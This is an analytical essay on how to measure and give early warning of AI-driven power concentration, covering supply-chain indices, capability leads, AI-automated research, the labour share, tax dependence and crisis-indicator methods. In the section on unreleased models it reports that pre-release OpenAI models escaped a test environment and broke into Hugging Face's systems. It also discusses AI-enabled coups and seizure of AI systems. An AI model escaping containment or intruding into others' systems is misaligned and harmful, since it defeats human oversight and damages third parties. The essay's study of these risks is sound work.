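Suppose the metal gallium makes up 0.1 percent of a chip's cost. If its price triples, the chip costs only 0.2 percent more to make. But if the supplier stops selling gallium, nobody can make the chip at any price. China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium and banned exports to the United States in 2024. No measure of prices would have shown the threat of losing that supply beforehand.

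*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* reports a low HHI for chips and hardware, 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a Gini coefficient of 0.881. The Gini coefficient is 0 if every company has the same number of ties and approaches 1 if one company has them all.

The two can differ so much because the HHI depends on how many large companies there are, while the Gini coefficient compares large companies with small ones. The network has 740 chip and hardware companies, and the top tenth have 85.5 percent of the ties. Imagine that those 74 companies shared their ties equally and the other 666 did the same with theirs:

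Gini = 0.855 − 0.10 = 0.755

HHI = 0.855² ÷ 74 + 0.145² ÷ 666 ≈ 0.01

This imaginary network would be extremely unequal, but no company in it would have much more than 1 percent of the ties. The real network's HHI is five times higher because a few companies, such as Nvidia, each have far more ties than the other companies in the top tenth.

According to the study, counting ties instead of revenue probably lowers the index too, because a small partnership counts as much as a $10 billion chip order. The Gini coefficient, by contrast, can overstate the danger. It would rise to about 0.94 if another 740 tiny companies with hardly any ties joined the network, even if nothing changed at the top. And because the study identifies ties from news articles and other public documents, some of the rise in concentration since 2022 could reflect heavier press coverage of famous companies.

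### How far ahead is the leader?

A developer's capability lead is easiest to understand as a length of time:

lead = date a rival reaches a given level − date the leader reached it

A lead can't be measured in months until the rival has caught up, so a company that is pulling away for good would show only a lead of "at least" so many months. Researchers also compare scores on the same day, but the result depends heavily on the test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI compared the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The two roughly tied on Epoch AI's index of standard tests, but Anthropic's model was 17 points ahead on tasks from Epoch AI's own work.

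Another gap is between closed models, which only their developers can run or license, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that since January 2026 open-weight models had trailed closed ones by four months, slightly more than in October 2025. A gap this short does not rule out a monopoly, because people who download a model still need chips to run it, and a constant delay can hide a growing difference in capability. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a model four months ahead has about twice as much of it, and if growth is a hundredfold a year, nearly five times as much.

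The most worrying gap is between a developer's unreleased models and the ones available to the public, and it is also the hardest to measure. 80,000 Hours notes that companies already use some models without releasing them. In July 2026, pre-release OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to news reports collected in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. The public learned what those models could do through this accident. Outsiders can't test models they can't access, so they can't say how large the gap was in late 2026.

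### When AI does the research

A lead could widen quickly if the leader's AI systems took over the work of improving AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, its AI model, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports the share of staff-assigned research tasks that the company's agents completed without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23 percent in March to about 46 percent in October.

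We can't use the two percentages to judge which company is ahead, because Anthropic's covers all its research and development, while OpenAI's covers only tasks of a certain length that people chose to give to an agent. OpenAI's average also combines very different success rates. Its agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time at writing code to serve models to users.

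A simple formula shows why the share matters. If AI does a fraction f of the work in almost no time, and people do the rest as fast as before, then:

research speed = 1 ÷ (1 − f)

If AI did 26 percent of the work, research would go 1.35 times as fast. At 90 percent it would go 10 times as fast, and at 99 percent 100 times. Most of the gain comes as the share approaches 100 percent, so research could speed up suddenly even if the share rises steadily. These estimates are optimistic, because AI systems also take time, people have to check their work, and experiments still need compute.

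The risk of a lasting lead depends less on one company's share than on how much sooner it automates than its rivals. Suppose the leader is four months ahead when automation doubles its research speed. If its rival also doubles its speed four months later, the leader stays four months ahead, but that lead now represents eight months of work at the old pace. If the rival can't automate, the leader does two years' worth of research at the old pace in the next year and ends the year sixteen months ahead by that measure.

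### Does extra compute buy a lasting advantage?

Even a leader with far more compute might not stay ahead in any way that matters. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare a frontier developer that spends more on compute every year with one on a fixed budget. Both benefit from better hardware and algorithms, so the effective compute of both grows, but the frontier developer's grows faster:

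gap after t years = P(bᵗC) − P(aᵗC)

P is a measure of performance, C is the compute both start with, and a and b are the yearly growth factors, with b larger than a. Fogelson and colleagues call a measure "meek" if the gap always shrinks to zero eventually, and "mighty" if it doesn't. "Meek" comes from the biblical promise that the meek will inherit the earth.

Any measure with a ceiling is meek. On a test with a maximum score of 100 percent, for instance, the leader runs out of room and the follower catches up. For measures without a ceiling, the dividing line is extraordinarily low. Even one that grows only as fast as the logarithm of the logarithm of compute leaves a permanent gap:

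log(log(bᵗC)) − log(log(aᵗC)) → log(log b ÷ log a)

Subject to some mild conditions, an unbounded measure has to grow even more slowly than this to be meek.

The same models can look weak or powerful depending on the measure. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. Suppose two developers' models each get 1 percent of steps wrong. Shared progress triples both developers' effective compute every year, and the leader also quadruples its spending, so its effective compute grows twelvefold. The table shows their error rates and the longest task, in steps, that each could finish without an error half the time.

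| Years | Errors per 10,000 steps, fixed budget | Errors per 10,000 steps, leader | Longest task, fixed budget | Longest task, leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 69 | 69 |
| 5 | 43 | 15 | 160 | 470 |
| 10 | 18 | 2 | 380 | 3,200 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.05 | 2,000 | 150,000 |

The gap in errors widens at first and then almost disappears, while the gap in task length keeps growing. A customer who needs a short contract checked would soon stop caring which model did it, but one who wants an AI system to run a company for a year would pay for the leading model.

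No company could quadruple its spending every year for twenty years. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and five years of quadrupling would take that to $51 trillion a year, over 40 percent of today's world output. If the leader stopped quadrupling after five years but kept its thousandfold advantage in compute, it would always be able to do tasks about three times as long as its rivals could. A permanent threefold advantage is much less alarming than one that doubles every few years.

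The argument also assumes that better algorithms spread to everyone. If the leader keeps its discoveries secret, followers catch up more slowly, though on a meek measure they still catch up as long as shared progress continues. That could take decades, and the leader might make its lead permanent before then.

Competitions are different because a tiny advantage can win the whole prize. A cheap phone can now beat the world chess champion, so extra compute no longer helps against people, but it can still decide a match between two chess programs. A contest between two armies' hackers is more like the match between programs, which suggests that military power could stay concentrated even while good AI became cheap for everyone else.

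Wide access can also be dangerous. Fogelson and colleagues point out that if a model becomes dangerous at some fixed level of capability, many small developers may eventually be able to build one. Governments that try to prevent this by restricting access could strengthen the few companies that still have access.

### Falling prices

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost $77 in a year and about 46 cents in three. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower fall of about 5- to 10-fold a year, with large differences between tasks. It also cites research in which the cost fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another.

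At any of these rates, small companies will soon be able to afford capabilities that only a rich company can afford today. But the price of reaching a fixed score shows how quickly others reach the leader's old position, not whether they are catching up with its current one. The leader's costs fall too. If costs fall 13-fold in a year, a company with a fixed budget can do 13 times as much work of the same quality, and one that also quadruples its spending can do 52 times as much.

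Falling prices are good evidence that no company has yet locked others out of ordinary AI work, but weak evidence about exclusive access to the best systems, because an unreleased model has no price. A break in the trend would be a more useful warning. If the cost of running models kept falling while customers' prices stayed the same, markups would be rising, and competition might have weakened. Analysts would first have to rule out a chip shortage as the cause. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting AI chips rose by about 30 percent in early 2026 because demand had outgrown supply.

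### Power without profits

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a small group seize a government without the support that coups have usually needed. They worry especially about exclusive access, where a few people in a company or government have far more capable AI than anyone else. Those people could use it for strategy, weapons development or hacking, and few others would know.

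80,000 Hours gives some reasons to doubt that seizing power with AI would be easy. Mature democracies almost never have coups, armies may be careful about which AI systems they trust, and taking over one institution falls far short of controlling a country, let alone the world. But a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power when the rest of the army stood aside, so AI could make a coup easier without replacing every soldier.

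How much warning outsiders would get depends on how the group gains its advantage. Stead and Hobbs distinguish a lead that builds gradually, one that grows rapidly because AI speeds up AI research, and an instant change, such as someone hacking an AI system or seizing control of it by force. Measures of compute and capability could reveal a gradual lead. The share of research done by AI would probably be the earliest sign of a rapid one, if the company kept publishing it. Neither would warn of an instant seizure, because the AI systems could be the same before and after it.

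For that case it makes more sense to measure how exposed a country is. Outsiders could ask what proportion of a government's AI systems come from one developer, whether a second supplier could replace them, and how many people would have to agree before the systems carried out an unusual order. Public contracts contain some of this information. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* ranks US federal agencies and the US military among the most "downstream" organisations, meaning that they mostly receive AI products and services from others. Depending on a supplier isn't sinister in itself, and armies have long bought aircraft from a handful of companies. Depending on one for AI adds a risk, because an AI system might carry out an order that a human pilot could refuse.

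Another possible sign is a developer keeping more of its compute for itself. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, after using more of it for research in 2024. A sharp move back towards internal use could mean that a company was keeping its best systems from the public, or that it was training its next product. To tell which, outsiders would need to know who had access to the resulting model. They might learn about civilian government access from contracts or from officials who use the model, but if an army had access, both the contract and the model could be secret.

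## What would show that ordinary people are losing their bargaining power?

Measures of compute and capability track who might gain power from AI, but Amodei also worries that everyone else could lose leverage. The argument is that governments treat people reasonably well partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If that is right, we should watch for signs that governments need people less, which could appear while elections and courts still look normal.

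### Why it might matter that rulers need people

Drago and Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that states and companies invest in people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or rebelling. If AI did nearly all work more cheaply than people, the financial reason would disappear. Parents might still want human teachers, but the government would have no financial reason to fund schools whose pupils would never earn a taxable wage. The argument fails if people remain worth hiring, or if voters can keep forcing governments to pay for things that bring in no revenue.

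*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) relies on a weaker premise about technology. AI only has to be a competitive alternative to people in most roles, and competition then pushes companies and governments to use it, without anyone planning a takeover. The paper's more doubtful premise is that voting and consumer choice have kept institutions serving people only because those institutions also needed people's labour and cooperation. It adds that redistribution could make things worse, because a government that pays everyone's income has leverage over them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

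The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel start from a stronger economic premise. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, ask what happens once machines can fully replace labour. Until now, extra machines have made workers more valuable, since a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. A standard formula shows how much depends on this:

capital income ÷ labour income = constant × (capital ÷ labour)^((σ − 1) ÷ σ)

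σ measures how easily capital can replace labour. Suppose workers get 60 percent of income and capital per worker doubles. If σ is 0.5, their share rises to 75 percent. If σ is 2, it falls to about 51 percent and keeps falling as capital accumulates. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates that found σ has been low in the United States. They expect advanced AI and robots to push it above 1.

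But they don't think democracy would have to collapse if wages became unimportant. They attribute that view to other researchers and reply that power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them. They also think redistribution would become easier in one respect, because governments would no longer have to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work.

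Each form of dependence suggests a measure:

| Rulers need people as | Possible measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Labour share | Also moves with prices and companies' market power |
| Taxpayers | Share of government revenue that comes from work | Depends on tax law |
| Soldiers and officials | Fewest people who could keep an army or agency running | Governments rarely publish it |
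| People who might strike | Output lost when they stop work | Few strikes could mean weak workers or generous employers |

### Workers' share of income

The labour share is the part of income that people receive for work:

labour share = (hourly pay × hours worked) ÷ value of output

The US labour share, which counts benefits and employers' contributions to them as pay, was 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It was 66.2 percent in late 1960, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026), and has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010.

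This series covers businesses outside farming, which produce about 76 percent of GDP. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) covers the whole economy and reports employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income. By that measure, 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of the country's income. Kulveit and colleagues, using international data, describe the US labour share as stable at around 60 percent for over a century. Because the levels differ this much, a warning threshold has to be set for a specific series.

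Part of the difference between estimates comes from the self-employed. When a café owner takes home $80,000, nobody can observe how much is pay for work and how much is a return on the coffee machines. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that owners earn the same hourly pay as employees in their sector. If that pay is $30 an hour and the owner works 2,000 hours, $60,000 counts as labour income and $20,000 as capital income.

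Revisions can also erase a record low. In September the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the second-quarter figure at 52.8 percent, a record low at the time. After the annual revision of the national accounts, the third quarter's 53.0 percent became the record low, so the second-quarter figure must have been revised upward. The third-quarter figure is due for revision on 8 December.

AI creates two further problems for the usual labour share. First, chips wear out or become obsolete quickly, and the measure counts the money spent replacing them as income that doesn't go to workers. Suppose a business produces $100 of output, pays its workers $53 and loses $15 to wear and obsolescence. Workers get 53 percent of the output but 62 percent of what remains after replacing the equipment. If the business bought chips that aged faster, the first percentage could fall while the second stayed the same.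 Second, the labour share includes a top AI researcher's $10 million pay package, so it could hold steady while most people's earnings fell. Median pay relative to GDP per person would be a better guide to ordinary workers' position.

Even a genuine fall in the labour share may have nothing to do with automation. The share falls whenever labour costs per unit of output rise more slowly than prices. According to figures published in August, labour costs per unit rose at an annual rate of 1.3 percent in the second quarter of 2026, while prices rose at 7 percent. That difference alone accounts for the drop in the labour share from 53.7 to 52.9 percent. If AI had been replacing workers on a large scale, we would expect a surge in productivity or a fall in hours. Productivity grew at a rate of only 1.4 percent, below its long-run average, and hours rose slightly.

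### What would a ten-point fall do to tax revenue?

The US government collected about $5.2 trillion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to the Treasury. That included $2.66 trillion in individual income tax, $1.75 trillion in payroll taxes and $450 billion in corporate income tax. If about 70 percent of individual income tax came from pay, then taxes on pay, including payroll taxes, raised $3.6 trillion, or 69 percent of federal revenue.

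Now suppose workers' share of national income fell by ten percentage points, from 49.6 to 39.6 percent, while total income stayed the same. Workers' pay would fall by a fifth. If the taxes on it fell in proportion, the government would lose:

$3.6 trillion × (10 ÷ 49.6) ≈ $730 billion a year

The loss would probably be larger if AI mainly replaced well-paid office workers, because they pay more than their share of income tax.

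The ten points would be worth about $3.1 trillion a year to the owners of capital. Crosby (2026) reports in *A new low for American workers* that corporate profits rose by 9 percent, or $400.9 billion, in the second quarter of 2026, so before the rise they had been running at about $4.5 trillion a year. Corporate income tax takes roughly a tenth of profits, so if the whole $3.1 trillion became corporate profit, it would bring in about $310 billion under current law. To recover the whole loss through corporate tax, Congress would have to take almost 16 percent of all profits.

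| Source of federal revenue | 2025 | After the fall, same tax rates | After the fall, corporate tax fills the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | $3.6 trillion (69%) | $2.9 trillion (60%) | $2.9 trillion (55%) |
| Corporate income tax | $0.45 trillion (9%) | $0.76 trillion (16%) | $1.2 trillion (23%) |
| Everything else | $1.2 trillion (22%) | $1.2 trillion (24%) | $1.2 trillion (22%) |

The table leaves out the tax that shareholders would pay on larger dividends and capital gains, which would shrink the gap. Congress could borrow to cover the rest of it, but that would make the government more dependent on its lenders.

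By Drago and Laine's test, the intelligence curse will be taking hold when government revenues look more like those of resource-rich states than like the OECD average. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022. Norway gets about 30 percent of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia 75 percent. Even if Congress filled the whole gap with corporate tax, the tax's share of US federal revenue would still be below oil's share in Norway, and taxes on work would supply more than half.

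American history gives a reason to distrust this test, though. Crosby notes that the business labour share was 63.9 percent in early 2000, so it has fallen by about eleven points. Yet the sources of federal revenue hardly changed. Payroll taxes supplied 32 percent of it in 2000 and 33 percent in 2025, while corporate tax slipped from 10 to 9 percent, partly because Congress cut the corporate tax rate in 2017. This could continue because, as Trammell and Patel explain, investors can move their money abroad more easily than workers can move themselves, so governments that compete for investment keep taxes on capital low. A government might therefore tax workers more heavily as their share of income fell, and its accounts would still show that it depended on them until tax revenue ran short.

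### Soldiers, officials and strikers

Kulveit and colleagues argue that soldiers and police can restrain a government by overthrowing it or letting others do so, and by refusing particular orders. The number of soldiers and police is a poor measure of either restraint. The American armed forces had about 12 million members in 1945, almost 9 percent of the population, and have about 1.3 million today, or 0.4 percent. Black Americans in the South gained effective voting rights in 1965, during a period when Americans should have lost political rights if democracy depended mainly on the need for mass armies.

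A better measure is how many people would have to refuse before an organisation stopped working:

refusals needed = total staff − fewest staff who could keep it running + 1

An agency that has 10,000 staff and needs 6,000 of them to operate would stop if 4,001 refused to work. If AI let it operate with 500, then 9,501 would have to refuse. Headcount would not show this change if the agency had not dismissed anyone.

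American agencies already publish a number close to the minimum staff needed to carry out a president's orders. Their shutdown plans state how many employees would have to keep working if Congress hadn't approved funding. The two numbers differ because those employees mostly protect life and property, but a steady fall in the published number at an agency that was adopting AI would be worth investigating. Armies' numbers matter most, but armies are less likely to publish them.

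Strikes lose force when employers can replace the strikers. In August 1981 about 13,000 American air traffic controllers walked out, and President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them. Supervisors, military controllers and people who hadn't joined the strike soon had most flights running again. The controllers had overestimated how much the country needed them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken unions by giving employers an alternative to union members.

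Comparing the output lost per striking worker in the same industry over time would show a loss of bargaining power better than counting strikes. If a port's cranes ran themselves, for instance, a dockworkers' strike that once stopped all its cargo might stop only a tenth of it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded 470 large strikes in 1952, 5 in 2009 and 33 in 2023, but these counts wouldn't reveal whether workers had lost bargaining power. Workers may strike rarely because they would lose, or because employers give in beforehand.

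### Do oil states show what happens?

Governments funded by oil need their citizens' taxes less, so they offer a partial test of the argument. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He found that countries which relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for income, religion and how democratic each country had been five years earlier. He suggested that this was because oil money lets rulers keep taxes low and buy support, pays for security forces, and brings growth without the education and skilled jobs that help people organise.

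Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that oil-rich and oil-poor countries differ in many other ways. Saudi Arabia might be a monarchy today even if nobody had found oil there. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they followed individual countries over time, in some cases back to 1800, and asked whether each became less democratic as its resource income grew. They found no such pattern, and in some of their results higher resource income was associated with more democracy.

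Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that Haber and Menaldo had combined two different periods. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Then many governments nationalised their oil industries and began to receive the money. Andersen and Ross used Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil did make transitions to democracy less likely after about 1980. They had a theoretical reason to split the data at this date, since oil can free rulers from relying on taxpayers only if the rulers get the money. This matters because researchers can often find an effect by choosing a convenient date. Their reply is persuasive, though it leaves only a few decades of evidence.

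The evidence that oil keeps autocrats in power is stronger than the evidence that it destroys democracies. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. So if AI income works like oil income, it would probably entrench autocracies before it threatened democracies like Norway.

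Oil states also show that people can be well looked after without having power. Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept most of the money. Eibl and Hertog think rulers spend more on their people when they see their survival threatened. Neither country became a democracy, so we can't judge from health and income statistics whether people could remove their government.

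The comparison could understate the danger from AI, because an oil state still needs people to pump the oil and staff the army, and its oil may run out. But AI profits go to private companies first. Governments will still need their other taxpayers unless they tax or seize those profits, much as oil states did when foreign companies kept the money. The companies' owners would then gain power before the government.

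### How much work can AI do, and how much is it doing?

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can complete real freelance projects, such as designing a building or editing a video. People compare each result with the work of the professional who was paid for the job, and count it as a success if a reasonable client would find the AI's version at least as good. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

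Employment hasn't changed nearly as much. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that hours worked in American businesses rose by 0.2 percent and output by 2.3 percent. Productivity grew by 2.1 percent, about its average since 1947. Hourly pay rose by 1 percent after inflation, about half as fast as productivity.

Totals like these could hide losses among particular groups. Drago and Laine predict that companies will first stop hiring junior office staff, then replace more senior people as AI improves. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, found possible early signs of this in the records of ADP, a large payroll company. Since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by 13 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. The analysis allowed for shocks that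 hit whole companies, such as higher interest rates, but AI isn't the only possible cause, because technology companies had hired unusually many junior programmers during the pandemic.

Among employment measures, hiring of young people would probably give the earliest warning, because companies can stop recruiting without the cost and bad publicity of dismissing anyone. The Remote Labor Index gives even earlier warning, but it measures AI's capabilities and doesn't show how employers will use them. It also covers only self-contained projects that people can do on a computer, which are a very small part of a nurse's or site manager's work.

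In Forethought's podcast interview *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, Trammell suggests looking further back in the production process to measure whether capital is becoming self-replicating, meaning that machines can build more machines without human help. One possible measure is the hours of human work that go into $1 million of new machinery, including all the suppliers' work. If that number fell towards zero, machines could be built with almost no human work, even if shops and hospitals still employed millions.

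### Why people might keep their leverage

Organisations may take a long time to change. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will transform society, but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit the pace more than AI's capabilities do. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet. The gap between the Remote Labor Index and the employment figures fits their view, but it would also appear in the early stages of a rapid change. If they are right, governments have more time to respond. However, a slow change could still end with few people needed, and it might attract less resistance.

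People may also move into new kinds of work. Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions* reports that the technology analyst Ben Thompson makes this objection to Trammell and Patel. Most people once worked on farms, and their descendants found other valuable things to do. Trammell and Patel say that labour's share of income could rise if people remained essential for some goods and services, because as AI made everything else cheap, people would spend more of their money on whatever still needed a human. But unlike farm machinery, sufficiently capable AI could also do the new jobs that displaced workers moved into.

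Economists often argue that people would still have work even if AI were better than them at everything, because of comparative advantage. Compute is limited, and its owners will put it to its most valuable uses, which leaves other tasks for people. This argument is correct, but it doesn't guarantee good pay. If $50 of compute can do what a bookkeeper does in an hour, employers won't pay the bookkeeper more than $50 an hour. If that cost fell 13-fold in a year, as Epoch AI estimates for the cost of reaching a fixed test score, the limit would drop below $4. The cost of replacing an hour of human work, compared with the wage for it, would therefore be a useful early measure of bargaining power in each occupation.

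People could also live on income from capital, but most don't own enough of it. Trammell and Patel report that 42 percent of Americans owned no shares in 2022. They also report that private companies, which small investors can rarely buy into, now hold 19 percent of corporate capital, up from 8 percent in 2000. They calculate that if all income came from capital and everyone's wealth earned the same return, the American Gini coefficient for income, where 1 is complete inequality, would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75. The highest ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

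Governments could spread ownership more widely. Trammell and Patel favour a steep tax on large holdings of capital, coordinated between countries so that investors can't escape it. Norway has used its oil money to build a fund worth over $300,000 per citizen. But Norwegians can't sell their part of the fund or vote its shares, and they influence it only through their elected government. If AI made human workers unnecessary, a fund like that would protect people's living standards for as long as they could vote out a government that tried to take it. Shares that people held and voted themselves would be harder to take away and give them some say in what the companies did.

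## Would any of these measures warn early enough?

A plausible warning sign isn't very useful until someone has tested it against past cases. Economists have tested indicators of financial crises this way since the 1990s, and bank regulators now use one of them.

Graciela Kaminsky and Carmen Reinhart made the standard method famous in *The Twin Crises* (1999), which covered 76 currency crises and 26 banking crises in 20 countries. They gave each indicator, such as exports or share prices, a threshold. An indicator sends a signal in any month when it crosses its threshold, and the researcher then checks whether a crisis follows within a fixed period, such as 24 months for a currency crisis. Every month falls into one of four groups:

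| | Crisis follows | No crisis follows |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Hit | False alarm |
| No signal | Miss | Correct silence |

Three numbers summarise the results:

hit rate = hits ÷ (hits + misses)

false-alarm rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct silences)

noise-to-signal ratio = false-alarm rate ÷ hit rate

An indicator with a ratio of 1 is useless, because it goes off as often in calm times as before crises. But a low ratio isn't enough by itself, because an indicator that never gave a false alarm but caught only one crisis in ten would have a perfect ratio of 0.

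Edison extended the method at the Federal Reserve in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* According to *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises*, Edison found that it could identify vulnerable countries but gave many false alarms and couldn't predict exactly when a crisis would come.

### The record of the credit gap

The indicator that regulators adopted is the credit-to-GDP gap:

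gap = (credit ÷ GDP) − long-run trend of (credit ÷ GDP)

If households and companies owe 160 percent of GDP and the trend is 150 percent, the gap is 10 percentage points. Basel III, the international banking rules that followed the 2008 crisis, suggests that regulators start making banks build up extra capital when the gap reaches 2 points, and require the maximum extra amount when it reaches 10.

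*Total credit as an early warning indicator for systemic banking crises* (Drehmann, 2013) tested the gap on 39 economies and 33 crises since 1970. A signal counted as correct if a crisis came within three years. The last column gives the false-alarm rate, which is the product of the two columns before it.

| Threshold (points) | Crises predicted | Noise-to-signal ratio | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
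| 2 | 91% | 0.48 | 44% |
| 4 | 85% | 0.41 | 35% |
| 6 | 82% | 0.33 | 27% |
| 8 | 79% | 0.26 | 21% |
| 10 | 70% | 0.22 | 15% |

These figures count credit from every source. When Drehmann counted only bank loans, the gap at a threshold of 10 caught just 48 percent of crises. In Britain, the bank-only measure showed no large build-up before the 2008 crisis because non-bank lenders supplied much of the boom's credit. Similarly, a measure of who owns AI chips barely registers OpenAI and Anthropic.

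Some of the errors are debatable. The gap sometimes signaled a crisis four or five years ahead, and the test counts those signals as false alarms, although a government that acts slowly might find them the most useful. German banks came under strain in the early 2000s without a full crisis. In 2008 they lost money mainly on American and Irish investments, which a measure of German borrowing couldn't have caught.

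Edge and Meisenzahl (2011) found that later revisions to the American gap were as large as the gap itself. The underlying data hardly changed, but each new year of data altered the estimated trend. Drehmann's test estimated the trend at each date using only data up to that date, so these revisions don't undo the gap's record. But they make decisions hard to defend, because a regulator who acted on a gap of 5 points might later learn that the gap had been zero. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2014), in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, accept that many of the criticisms have merit. The alternatives have problems too. VoxEU's *The BIS credit-to-GDP gap and its critiques* describes a trade-off between a stable signal and an early one, and concludes that there is no compelling reason to replace the gap. Central Banking's *BIS economists test fixes for credit-to-GDP gap* reports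 similar doubts about the proposed fixes.

Anyone calculating a similar gap for the wealth of the richest would have to decide whether the rise in that wealth since 1980 is a departure from the trend or the new trend.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose an indicator goes off in 80 percent of dangerous cases and 20 percent of safe ones, which is about as good as the credit gap at a threshold of 8. Suppose also that 5 percent of cases are dangerous. Out of 1,000 cases, 50 are dangerous and the indicator catches 40 of them. It also goes off in 190 of the 950 safe cases:

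alarms that are right = 40 ÷ (40 + 190) = 17 percent

So five alarms out of six would be false. Still, the chance of danger after an alarm is about one in six, up from one in 20, which could justify an inquiry but hardly a break-up. Silence is more reassuring, since only 10 of the 770 silent cases, or 1.3 percent, are dangerous.

Combining indicators can help a lot. The table assumes that each indicator is as good as the one above and that their errors are unrelated.

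| Rule for raising the alarm | Dangerous cases caught | Safe cases with an alarm | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 80% | 20% | 17% |
| Either of two | 96% | 36% | 12% |
| Both of two | 64% | 4% | 46% |
| At least two of three | 90% | 10% | 31% |
| All three | 51% | 0.8% | 77% |

The "at least two of three" rule looks best for most purposes because it beats a single indicator in every column. Requiring all three makes an alarm much more credible but misses half of the dangerous cases.

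The gain depends heavily on the errors being unrelated. Suppose a stock-market boom causes three quarters of the false alarms from two indicators. Both then go off in about 15 percent of safe cases instead of 4 percent. Even if both still go off in 64 percent of dangerous cases, only 18 percent of the joint alarms are right, barely better than for one indicator.

Many measures of concentrated power rise when investors become excited about AI. These include the largest fortunes, top wealth shares and founders' combined wealth, so a rise in all three is little more evidence of danger than a rise in one. Voting rights, payroll records and shares of compute have different flaws, so they are more useful to combine with a wealth measure than another wealth measure would be. This is the statistical case for Domhoff's advice to use several signs whose flaws are unrelated.

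### Does inequality predict democratic erosion?

Nobody can run these tests on AI-driven entrenchment, because it hasn't happened. The nearest substitute is *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century* (2024), in which Rau and Stokes studied whether unequal democracies were more likely to erode, meaning that elected leaders weakened the courts, legislatures, media and elections that limited their power. Their data cover 92 democracies from 1995 to 2020 and include 23 spells of erosion in 22 countries. The spells lasted nine years on average.

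Rau and Stokes took their cases from the political scientist Melis Laebens. To qualify, a country had to decline significantly within five years on at least one of five indicators of how well courts and legislatures check the government. It also had to decline on at least one of seven indicators concerning the media, civil society and elections. Laebens then excluded declines that didn't result from a leader's power grab.

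The simplest model uses only the Gini coefficient for income after taxes and benefits, on a scale from 0 to 100:

chance of erosion in a given year = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(4.934 − 0.067 × Gini))

Each extra Gini point raises the odds of democratic erosion by about 7 percent. Sweden, with a Gini of 26.4, had a predicted 4 percent chance of erosion. The United States, at 38.4, had an 8.4 percent chance, and South Africa, the most unequal democracy in the data, had a 31 percent chance. The link held when Rau and Stokes allowed for national income, political polarisation and the age of the democracy, and when they compared each country with itself over time.

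A model using the Gini, GDP per person and the calendar year scores 80 percent on a standard test of prediction, meaning that it gives a country-year with erosion a higher risk than one without four times out of five. That doesn't mean 80 percent of its warnings would be right. Part of the score comes from the calendar year, since erosion became more common over time. A model with only polarisation and the year scores 83 percent, and adding the Gini raises that to 88 percent.

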